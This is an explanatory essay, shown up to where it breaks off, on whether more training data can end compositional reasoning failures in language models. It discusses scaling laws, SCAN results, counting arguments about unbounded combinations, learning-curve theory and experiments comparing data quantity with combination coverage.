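# Can more data fix failures of compositional reasoning when the possible combinations are unbounded?

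## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Compositional reasoning means combining several pieces of knowledge to answer a question that none of them answers alone. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, do this often. They also have a characteristic failure, in which a model can give every piece correctly when asked for each separately but still gets the combined question wrong. Researchers disagree about whether more training data will fix this. Some argue that it cannot, because the possible combinations of ideas outnumber the examples in any dataset.

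In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking a model which came first, the telephone or flight. The model may recall both dates and still fail to compare them. To isolate errors in combining facts, they counted a question only if the model gave each fact consistently across several rewordings and answered each sub-question correctly by itself. Three fairly small models scored almost the same on the stability measure for single facts (between 87.7% and 89.9%). On questions that join two facts, one model failed none of 17, another 3 of 25, and the third 9 of 19. These samples are tiny, and the models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, but ignorance of the facts can hardly explain such different failure rates.

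Larger models show something similar on harder material. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model to break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps, then tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every tested step alone but failed the whole problem, even when given the list of steps and their answers. The range drops to 24–37% without the problems that a review flagged as grading errors. These shares don't represent mathematics in general, because the researchers picked problems on which a small model had already shown this pattern. They also left the final step, which combines the intermediate results, out of the separate tests because it would have given away the answer. Some of the failures may therefore come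 from lacking the skill needed for that step.

Even unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models failed more often on tasks they had solved three times out of three when several of those tasks were put in the same prompt. The exceptions were two datasets whose tasks need little reasoning.

In its strongest form, the claim is that more data will make failures of compositional reasoning rarer but will not end them, even though models combine skills all the time, often in ways their training data never showed. A model learns to combine skills from a finite set of examples, while the possible combinations are unbounded. However much data developers add, some combinations will be far from all of it, and the model will keep failing on some of those even though it has learned every skill they require.

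### Language models and scaling laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol). In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model makes this prediction repeatedly on a very large body of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Modern models routinely train on trillions of tokens, while a human learner is exposed to roughly 10 to 100 million words, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025).

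Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss, or average prediction error, falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For data the law is L = (K / D)^0.095, where L is the loss, D is the number of tokens and K is a constant. Doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%, so halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Each law holds only while the other two quantities are not limiting performance.

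Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their curves, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), includes an explicit floor in the formula L = F + A × C^(−α). Here C is model size, data or computation, F is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and α is a small exponent. The textbook treats the formula as a local fit to measurements, with a slope that varies between settings.

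The loss is an average over all the text. A combination that appears once in a billion tokens barely affects that average, so the loss can fall smoothly whether or not the model is getting better at that combination. Scaling laws are good evidence that more data helps overall, but they don't by themselves show whether the claim about rare combinations is true.

### Skills, combinations and compact rules

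A skill is a basic piece of knowledge or procedure that can combine with others, such as "take the father of" or "compute a greatest common divisor". A combination is a task that needs two or more skills, together or in sequence. For example, the telephone question requires recalling two dates and comparing them. Compositional generalization is success on combinations that were absent from training, although each skill in them was present. Checking what was absent is often impractical for a model trained on trillions of tokens, which is one reason so many of the experiments use small artificial languages.

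A compact rule is a short description that gives the right answer for every combination, so nobody has to store the combinations one by one. For example, someone who has learned column addition can add numbers that nobody has added before, even though there is no limit to the possible sums. If such a rule exists and training leads a model to it, the number of combinations stops mattering, but the number may matter a lot if the model learns a looser pattern instead.

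### From a philosophical argument to an experiment

The dispute is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorizing an enormous phrase book. A learner can memorize any page of a phrase book without the others, but anyone who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange. A neural network might handle both sentences, but they found nothing in its design that would prevent it from handling only one.

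Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument differs from the modern claim in two ways. First, they allowed that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol system, so they asked what explains systematic thought and did not predict what networks would fail to do. The modern claim is a prediction about behavior. Second, they took care not to rest the systematicity argument on an infinity of sentences. A pair such as "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" is enough for their argument, while the modern claim depends on a large number of possible combinations.

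In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the old thought experiment into a test named SCAN. The learner translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, which consist of 102 simple commands and every ordered pair of them joined by "and" or "after". A grammar of only 20 rules generates all of this (*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, 2022), so a compact rule certainly exists.

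Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which predate today's models, from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended on which commands the researchers held back.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
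| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the first row, one network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right, so it was not looking up stored answers. The last row shows a clear failure. The networks were trained on "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice", but could not produce the right output for "jump twice". Lake and Baroni attributed the better results for "turn left" to the training outputs. The left-turn action also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action appeared only in the answer to "jump".

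Lake and Baroni then added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. So data of the right kind helped a good deal, though they suspected that a person would have needed none of it.

The length test confronts networks with unfamiliar combinations as well as unfamiliar lengths. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern of the form "walk around left thrice", which never appears in training because it alone takes 24 actions.

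Five years later, a large language model solved SCAN without being trained on it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 two sets of worked examples. Eight showed how to break a long command into shorter ones, so that "look around right thrice" becomes "look right", then "look around right", then the full command. Another 14 showed how to translate commands into actions. The model translated the pieces in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt. It scored 99.7% on the length test and did as well on the other splits.

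When the same model was given the 14 translation examples but the commands were not broken down, it scored 16.2% if it wrote out its reasoning and 16.7% if it did not. In this test, writing out steps helped only when the steps were small enough. The low scores also suggest that the model had not simply memorized SCAN, which had been public for years. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN construction, and wrote the decompositions themselves. In effect, they gave the model the compact rule to apply, whereas the recurrent networks had to find it from data.

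The best-known modern statement of the claim comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the post *Breaking news*, "There will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." The post discussed a 2024 preprint which found that models handling both images and text need exponentially more data for each equal step of improvement on tasks they were not specifically trained for. Marcus has argued since 1998 that networks generalize within the space around their training examples but have serious trouble beyond it. He still calls the models useful, chiefly as groundwork for a later kind of system, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

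### Three standards for closing the gap

People who argue about whether more data can fix these failures often apply different standards. Some want low average error on realistic tasks. Some want reliability on every combination, which the word "never" in Marcus's statement seems to require. Others ask whether a model matches people on the same unfamiliar problems. Zhou and colleagues' 99.7% accuracy on SCAN meets the first standard but not the second, because the model got 13 commands wrong. In one of those, it had to repeat a four-part action three times and produced nine parts instead of twelve.

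Another standard is parity with human performance. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small network on 100,000 miniature tasks, each with its own invented grammar, so that it got constant practice at using new words in combination. They then gave the network and 25 people the same test, in an invented language whose words stand for colored circles or for operations on them. The network reached parity on this test, with 82.4% of its answers correct compared with 80.7% for people.

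In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a sister network on 100 randomly generated expressions in the test language. Lake and Baroni had trained this network on the same tasks but with only strictly correct answers. It got 51 expressions right under every assignment of words to colors, 24 right under only some assignments, and 25 wrong under every assignment. A network of this kind can therefore match people on a set of problems and still be far from reliable on every combination. Nobody tested people on the new expressions, so we don't know whether the network matches them there, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

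People scored 80.7%, so they fail the strictest standard too. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed human errors to limits of memory and attention, which pencil and paper can relieve, and held that the underlying ability remains systematic. Part of the dispute is whether a network's errors can be excused in the same way.

The record of the newest systems has not settled it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) sets a report by Apple researchers, in which accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, beside gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The main camps are these:

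- Marcus and other critics of scaling expect failures outside the range of the training data to persist until a different approach replaces the present one.
- Goodale and Mascarenhas, along with *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), maintain that networks still lack the systematic composition that people have.
- Griffiths and colleagues reply that networks compare well with people when both face the same tests, while granting that a smaller gap remains.
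- Defenders of scaling, such as the blogger Scott Alexander in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, regard human reasoning as itself a messy approximation to the ideal, and so see no missing ingredient that networks could never acquire.
- Advocates of built-in structure point to results like one in the review *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, where a program designed to learn rules of composition solved every SCAN split from 14 examples; Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, among others, have proposed different changes to the design of models.

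## The counting argument step by step

People who think that data can never be enough usually start from a count. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The possible combinations of skills outnumber the examples in any dataset that anyone could collect.
2. Many combinations will therefore never appear in training.
3. A learner is reliable only on combinations that it has seen, or nearly seen.
4. So no amount of data will make it reliable on all of them.

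*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) makes this argument about images. A graphics program that draws a single object might have 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, it can produce 10^39 different pictures. Yuille and Liu concluded that capturing the variety of real scenes would take exponentially large datasets, which nobody can build. Their version of the third premise was that a network works roughly like a dictionary of templates, so it can fill in between the patterns in its training data but cannot go much beyond them. They made an exception for tasks with little variety, such as medical imaging, where the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum.

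The conclusion follows from the first and third premises, but the third depends on what counts as "nearly seen". If every new arrangement of familiar parts counts, the premise is easy to accept, but the argument no longer rules anything out. If only close copies count, the premise is a strong claim about how networks learn and needs evidence. The conclusion is also about reliability on every combination, which is the strictest standard. Estimating average error also requires knowing how often the missing combinations come up, which the count doesn't show.

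### How many combinations a corpus can hold

Suppose there are 1,000 skills and a combination is any set of them. There are about 4.1×10^10 sets of four, 8.3×10^12 sets of five and 2.6×10^23 sets of ten. A corpus of 3×10^13 tokens holds 3×10^10 passages of 1,000 tokens. If each passage exercises one set of four skills and no set repeats, the corpus covers 72% of the sets of four. If the sets turn up at random, repeats reduce this to about 52%.

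A passage of 1,000 tokens is a page or two of text, so counting only one set of four skills in it is a low estimate. A passage that uses ten skills contains 210 different sets of four and 252 different sets of five. The table repeats the count with these numbers, again assuming that sets appear at random.

| Skills combined | Possible sets | Share covered, one set per passage | Share covered, ten skills per passage |
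|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1×10^10 | 52% | practically all |
| 5 | 8.3×10^12 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.4×10^15 | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.6×10^23 | 1 in 9 trillion | 1 in 9 trillion |

If each passage uses ten skills, the average set of four appears about 150 times. So the first premise is false for small combinations and true by a wide margin for large ones. The size at which it becomes true depends on how many skills we assume each passage uses.

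The assumed corpus size is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models train on tens of trillions of words and that datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Its list, which runs to August 2025, includes Meta's Llama 4 at 3.0×10^13, Alibaba's Qwen3 at 3.6×10^13 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 1.5×10^14. With ten skills per passage, a corpus the size of gpt-oss-120b's would cover 99% of the sets of five skills but almost none of the sets of ten.

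Dataset growth does little to change this. Going from four skills to five multiplies the number of sets by about 200, and going from nine to ten multiplies it by about 100. Datasets growing 3.7-fold a year would need around four years to make up for each added skill. Showing a model every set of ten once would take 2.6×10^26 tokens, hundreds of billions of times the size of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

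These counts could be too low or too high. Order often matters, and ten skills can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, so the true number of combinations may be much higher. But many sets of skills don't make up any task that a person would want done. Similarly, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but only about 130 million of them occurred in its dataset. Most of the other 95% may be gibberish that a model loses little by never seeing.

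### Weighting combinations by use

Failing on a combination does no harm if nobody ever asks for it. The unseen share of use is therefore a better measure than the number of missing combinations. It is the chance that the next combination someone needs never appeared in training.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculated this share for the simplest possible learner, which stores every example and fails on anything new. Let p_i be the frequency of the i-th commonest item. The learner fails on that item if it was absent from all N training samples, which has probability (1 − p_i)^N, and then comes up in the test, which has probability p_i. Adding over all items gives the unseen share:

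U(N) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N

Many things in language follow a power law, in which p_i falls as i^(−a) for some exponent a. A word list with a close to 1 is the familiar case, known as Zipf's law. The larger a is, the more of the use falls on the commonest items. For a above 1, a rough derivation takes three steps:

- An item much commoner than 1 in N has almost certainly appeared in training, and a much rarer one almost certainly has not. The boundary lies at a rank of about N^(1/a).
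- The combined frequency of all items beyond rank r shrinks as r^(−(a−1)).
- Putting N^(1/a) in place of r gives an unseen share that shrinks as N^(−(a−1)/a).

The benefit of more data then depends heavily on a. The last column below uses Hutter's formula for the constant in front of the power law and assumes one combination per sample.

| Exponent a | Effect of ten times the data on the unseen share | Data needed to halve it | Unseen share after 3×10^10 samples |
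|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | falls by 68% | 4 times as much | 0.0005% |
| 1.5 | falls by 54% | 8 times as much | 0.04% |
| 1.1 | falls by 19% | about 2,000 times as much | 13% |

Hutter checked the first and last of these exponents against exact learning curves, and the fitted slopes were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091. The predicted 0.091 is also close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for the effect of data on language models. This match is only suggestive, since many mechanisms can produce a power law. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

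Whether the calculation supports the counting argument depends on a. Infinitely many combinations stay unseen in every row, but at a = 1.5 a pure memorizer would meet a new one only about once in 2,800 tries. At a = 1.1 it would meet one about every eight tries, and no realistic increase in data would help it much.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that samples are independent and that seeing an item once is enough to learn it, as Zhao and Ren (2026) state in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. It also assumes an unlimited supply of items, an exponent above 1, and frequencies that don't change.

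If the number of combinations is finite, the unseen share eventually falls exponentially, but this can take a very large number of samples. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the unseen share as e^(−N/K) after N samples, for K equally common combinations. If the 2.6×10^23 sets of ten skills were equally common, practically 100% of them would remain unseen after 3×10^10 samples.

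The exponent may also be below 1. In Wall Street Journal text, Ha, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues, in *Extension of Zipf's Law to Words and Phrases*, measured about 0.66 for two-word strings and between 0.34 and 0.42 for five-word strings. They got a value near 1 only after pooling words and strings of all lengths. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has to stop or steepen somewhere, because otherwise the frequencies would add up to infinity. Until it does, rare items account for most of the use, and coverage is worse than anything in the table. However, strings of words are only a stand-in for combinations of skills, and nobody knows the exponent for skills.

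Rare combinations can matter out of proportion to their frequency. Yuille and Liu's example is a baby sitting in the road, which almost never appears in the data for self-driving cars. Zhao and Ren's version of the formula accounts for this by letting the loss from missing an item fall with rank at its own rate b, which changes the exponent from (a − 1)/a to (b − 1)/a. If frequency falls with exponent 1.5 but loss falls only with exponent 1.2, ten times the data reduces the total loss from unseen items by 26%, compared with 54% in the table.

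People also keep coming up with new things to ask. Google has long reported that about 15% of each day's searches are new to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the figure was 25% in 2007 and has stood at 15% since 2013. Over roughly that period, searches rose from 1.2 trillion to more than 5 trillion a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. If the frequency of each possible search had stayed fixed, the share of new ones should have kept falling. Google's John Mueller had expected that too, and he attributed the steady figure to life continuing to change, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*.

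In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) directly measured how often strings in ordinary text are missing from a training corpus. They indexed the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens, and looked up strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. Only 5% of the two-token strings were missing, but 98% of the ten-token strings were. So the second premise holds even for fairly short strings weighted by how often they are used, and a learner that only stored strings from the corpus would have no match for nearly all the ten-token strings in new text.

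Language models clearly do more than that. Merrill and colleagues found that in text written by Pythia-12B, a fairly small model trained on the Pile, 93% of the ten-token strings were new. Changing one word is enough to make a string new, though, and a new string can be wrong. The models also predicted strings more accurately when those strings were frequent in the training data. So exposure matters, but the models can produce strings they haven't seen. That leaves the third premise, which is about how far beyond its examples a learner can get.

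### Arbitrary combinations and rule-governed ones

If someone fills each cell of a table by rolling a die, a learner who has seen every cell but one still cannot predict the last one better than chance. Each cell needs its own example, so the third premise is true for tables like this.

Parts of language are also like this. Nobody can work out what "kick the bucket" means from "kick" and "bucket", or get "went" from "go" by the rule that turns "walk" into "walked". The same is true of any domain whose parts interact without a pattern, such as a legal code full of special exemptions. More data still helps, because common exceptions turn up often, but each exception has to be learned separately.

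Now suppose the table follows a rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables for operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 is close to 6. After training on half of the roughly 9,300 cells, the network filled in the other half almost perfectly.

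The network memorized its half of the table within 1,000 training steps, but its accuracy on the missing cells hardly moved for 100,000 steps and only approached 100% after about a million. The data stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had tested the network early would have wrongly concluded that it needed more examples.

Similarity to stored examples can't easily explain this success, because the symbols had no similarities at the start. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) describes it as established that transformers generalize on such tables by recovering the structure of the underlying mathematical group. In that case the third premise is false, at least if "nearly seen" means resembling a stored example.

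Learning theory explains why the number of combinations can stop mattering. A rule that is wrong on 1% of cases has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 random examples without a mistake. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, a short description leaves few candidate rules, so it is unlikely that any bad one slips through. At most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the resulting guarantee for a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its n examples. If the true rule takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

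error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 10,000 bits, about 700,000 examples are enough to bring the error to 1% or less with 99% confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so the answer is the same for a million inputs as for Yuille and Liu's 10^39 images. In this standard result, the data only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and Yang and colleagues point out that having a million times more hypotheses adds just 20 bits. Yuille and Liu took learning theory to require far more data than there are hypotheses.

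The formula also covers arbitrary tables. A table of 4.1×10^10 unrelated yes-or-no answers, one for each set of four skills, takes about 4.1×10^10 bits to describe because it can't be compressed. The number of examples needed then grows with the number of combinations, as in the counting argument. Most real domains presumably lie between the two cases, with a core of rules and a long list of exceptions.

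Even when a rule is compact, the learner has to see each part of it often enough. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyzes artificial data that a grammar generates level by level. In its model, the learner acquires each production rule (an instruction for expanding one symbol into several) once that rule has appeared often enough, without needing to see every combination of rules. But the more rules an example depends on, the more likely it is to include one the learner lacks. If the learned rules account for 99% of use at each point and an example depends on eight of them, about 8% of examples will contain at least one missing rule.

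The guarantee also applies only to average error on cases from the same source as the training examples. The result therefore answers the counting argument if the goal is low average error, but a model with low average error, like one with low loss, can still fail on rare combinations.

### Why a compact rule may go unlearned

A network won't necessarily learn a compact rule just because one exists, though some critics of the counting argument are too quick to assume it will. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. This rule fits on half a line, yet their network failed to generalize within the allotted training even when it saw 95% of the table. It had memorized the cells it was trained on, and Power and colleagues describe the data as "effectively random" to such a model.

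So whether a domain counts as rule-governed depends partly on the learner. A description that is short in algebraic notation can be very long in terms of what a small transformer easily computes. Training choices also matter. In another of the experiments, weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. Small networks can represent exponentially many composed tasks, but some composed functions are very hard to find by training.

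More fundamentally, many rules fit any finite dataset. Two rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere, and the data alone can't determine which is right. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, argue that a learner should look for the most compact model that explains the data, just as a few rules explain every possible game of Go. They doubt that a single large network trained end to end will find it. Such a network has to both store its knowledge and compute answers from it, and the capacity that helps it compute answers also makes it easy to learn an overcomplicated model.

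Other work is more optimistic about which solutions networks learn. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites evidence that large transformers tend towards solutions with short descriptions. Such a bias can help a model generalize beyond its training data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) offers a theory of how simplicity can lead to correct answers where there are no training examples, even when several models fit the observed data equally well.

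This works as long as the right rule is the simplest one that fits. Yang and colleagues describe how it can go wrong. Suppose a model learns from worked calculations in which the result of some inner step always happens to equal the final answer. Copying that result is then a shorter rule than doing the calculation, and it fits every training example, but it fails when the two values differ. They prove that a model can predict complete calculations perfectly and still fail when asked for one of the inner steps alone. A preference for simplicity makes this worse because it favors the shortcut. More calculations of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few in which the two values differ would rule the shortcut out.

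Yuille and Liu contrasted Newton's laws, which need very few free parameters, with Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted well but needed a lot of data to determine its details. Seven years later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) described a transformer trained to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were very accurate, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which differed between slices of the data. They concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics.

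The data in this case followed a compact rule, Newton's force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the law failed to emerge in the network even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens. The network could do well on its task without the law because its heuristics already predicted the orbits. This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right rule, but it is weaker evidence about what more data can do, because all of the data came from the same prediction task.

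### Would the argument also condemn people?

If the counting argument worked as it stands, it would apply to people too. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about 10^9 images a year, which is fewer than 10^11 even in a long life, while there are 10^39 possible pictures of one object. In language, people handle new combinations better than models do despite having taken in far less text, and the argument would lead one to expect the opposite. A person who has taken in 100 million words has seen or heard the equivalent of about 100,000 passages of 1,000 words, while the corpus in the earlier count has 3×10^10. A pure memorizer trained on 100,000 passages would find 41% of combinations new at a = 1.1, compared with 13% for one trained on the whole corpus. Yet people cope with new combinations well enough that critics use them as the standard for models.

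Yuille and Liu anticipated this objection. They reply, as do Bengio and Hu, that people learn differently. Infants seem to build causal models of their surroundings, including a naive physics, which let them learn from little data. Bengio and Hu add that human working memory holds only a few concepts at a time, which forces people to store knowledge in compact, reusable pieces. For example, someone who moves to a country where traffic keeps to the other side doesn't have to learn to drive again. In machine learning terms, people have strong inductive biases, meaning that they favour some rules over others before seeing any data.

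The reply is good, but it changes the argument. If the right biases let people generalize from a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, then the number of combinations is not the obstacle. A network is limited by its own biases, which the counting argument doesn't address. Yuille and Liu more or less accept this. They expect that a system could learn parts and a grammar for combining them from finite data and still handle a combinatorial number of cases. They are pessimistic about deep networks "in their current forms", which in 2018 meant networks much smaller than today's and trained mostly on labeled images.

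The same limit applies to people when the cases are arbitrary. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* points out that research on people doing debugging, assembly and repair work independently produced the same formula linking the power law of frequencies to the power law of learning. In such work, people seem to master situations roughly in order of how often they come up, as Hutter's memorizer does.

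Engineers can build better biases into a network's design, as many critics recommend, but training can also supply some of them. Griffiths and colleagues cite work in which meta-learning, or practice on many small learning tasks, enabled a network to learn formal languages from a handful of examples. Lake and Baroni's network acquired its skill with invented words in much the same way. In both cases, data changed how the network learned from later data, a possibility that the third premise ignores. But the researchers designed the practice tasks for that purpose, and training on ordinary text may not have the same effect.

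## More examples compared with more kinds of combination

Developers can add training data by collecting more examples of combinations that a model has already seen or by collecting new combinations. Only new combinations raise combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training. Several research groups have varied either the number of examples or the coverage while holding the other fixed. Coverage usually matters more, but how much of it a model needs depends on what it has to combine.

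### How often the parts appear

Marcus wrote that there will never be enough data when discussing *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, a preprint by Udandarao and colleagues (2024). They compared a model's accuracy on a concept, such as a type of object, with how often that concept occurred in the training data. Equal gains in accuracy on a concept required exponentially more examples of it. For example, if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 9,000 examples and the five after that another 90,000. Accuracy was lowest on concepts that never occurred in the training data.

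This is discouraging, but it concerns single concepts and leaves open what happens when a model combines concepts it knows. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. They picked items from two standard collections of captioned photographs. The objects in each item had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. The models found the right picture for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. They did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture.

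The frequency of the separate objects predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the frequencies with a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. A caption with one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times therefore scores the same as a caption with two objects seen 10,000 times each. Doubling either frequency raises the mean by 41%, but that takes 100 more pictures for the rare object and a million more for the common one. So they recommend balancing the objects in a dataset, which could improve results without enlarging the dataset.

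If this held generally, the counting argument would be much weaker. The captions in the test collections mention 945 types of object, which make about 446,000 pairs, but the model would need enough examples only of each object, not of every pair. However, this is an easy kind of combination, because a system could find pictures with a dog and then keep those that also have an umbrella, without detecting how the two relate. Wiedemer and colleagues expect harder cases, such as attaching the right attributes to each of several objects, to be less predictable. Their definition of a new combination is also lenient, since a caption with three objects counts as new even if every pair of them appeared in the training data.

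### More pictures from the same cells

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examines how networks attach attributes to objects. Each picture combines two properties, such as color and shape. If each property has n possible values, the combinations form an n × n grid. The training set contains k combinations for each value, so it fills n × k of the n² cells. Pictures in the same cell vary in other ways, such as position or background. After training, the network has to name both properties in pictures from the empty cells.

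With n = 3 and k = 2, the network trained on six of the nine cells. Accuracy was close to 100% on those six but much lower on the other three. Accuracy at naming an object's orientation fell by only 3% on one dataset, while accuracy at recognizing digits fell by about 78% on another.

With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 7,500 to 30,000, and to 120,000 on two of the datasets, to test whether more data would help. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on seen ones.

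This is a clear but extreme case of more data failing to help. Suppose every training picture shows a red square, a green circle or a blue triangle. The labels "red" and "square" then always go with the same pictures, and nothing in the data shows which label refers to the color. No learner could work that out from a million more red squares. The failure at k = 2 is more worrying because those pictures contain enough information to tell color from shape.

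With the size of the dataset fixed, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations rose when they added values to each property, and also when they included more combinations from the same grid. Their setup favored the networks, even choosing the best version of each by its score on the test combinations, so careless training is unlikely to explain the poor results at low coverage.

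An earlier experiment on language separates variety from quantity more cleanly. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN, the test of translating commands into actions. They added new verbs, such as "sprint", that behave just like the old ones. The test commands use "around right", a combination the networks had not seen.

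| Training set | Accuracy on "around right" |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% |
| Twice as large, with some new verbs | 73.0% |
| Same size as the doubled set, with many more verbs | 96.1% |
| Twenty times as large, with many more verbs | 99.4% |

Most of the gain came from variety, since the third row has no more examples than the second. With the twentyfold set, accuracy on combinations with "jump" rose from 3.5% to 99.7%. Lake and Baroni had to add combinations with "jump" itself to get an improvement, but here all the added examples used other verbs. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal argue that more varied examples are harder to memorize, while the rule stays the same size, so training favors the rule.

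The effect was much weaker on questions that people had written for a database. Accuracy on these rose from 42.4% to 47.9% with the twentyfold set, then fell to 45.7% with a set ten times larger than that. Human questions vary in many ways besides their nouns and verbs, so new words alone couldn't supply all the missing variety. When the researchers arranged training so that the same examples kept recurring, accuracy on the original set of questions fell to 24.8%.

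### Additive representations

Uselis and colleagues also looked at what changes inside a network as coverage rises. A network turns each picture into a representation, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. They call representations linearly factored when they are additive. That means that the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, and that red contributes the same vector whatever the shape. They describe three phases:

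- When the network trains on less than about 10% of the combinations, it picks up features that happen to work on those combinations. It does no better than chance on new ones. Even a simple classifier trained afterwards on every combination can't reliably recover color and shape from its representations.
- Between roughly 25% and 75%, such a classifier recovers both properties perfectly. But the representations are only partly additive, and accuracy on new combinations is 60–80%.
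- Above 75%, sums of this kind account for more than 80% of the variation in the representations. The vectors for the two properties are nearly at right angles, and accuracy on new combinations passes 90% on most of the datasets.

The middle phase is the interesting one, because the network has the information about color and shape and still gets many new combinations wrong.

A small grid shows why an additive arrangement is so valuable. To keep it simple, let each representation be a single number. The network has seen six combinations, two for each color and two for each shape:

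| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 | 21 | ? |
| Green | ? | 24 | 54 |
| Blue | 16 | ? | 56 |

If each number is the sum of a color part and a shape part, the missing numbers can be calculated. A red circle is 21 and a green circle is 24, so a red triangle must also be 3 less than a green one, which makes it 54 − 3 = 51. Similarly, a green square is 11 + 3 = 14. Blue exceeds red by 5 for squares, so a blue circle is 21 + 5 = 26.

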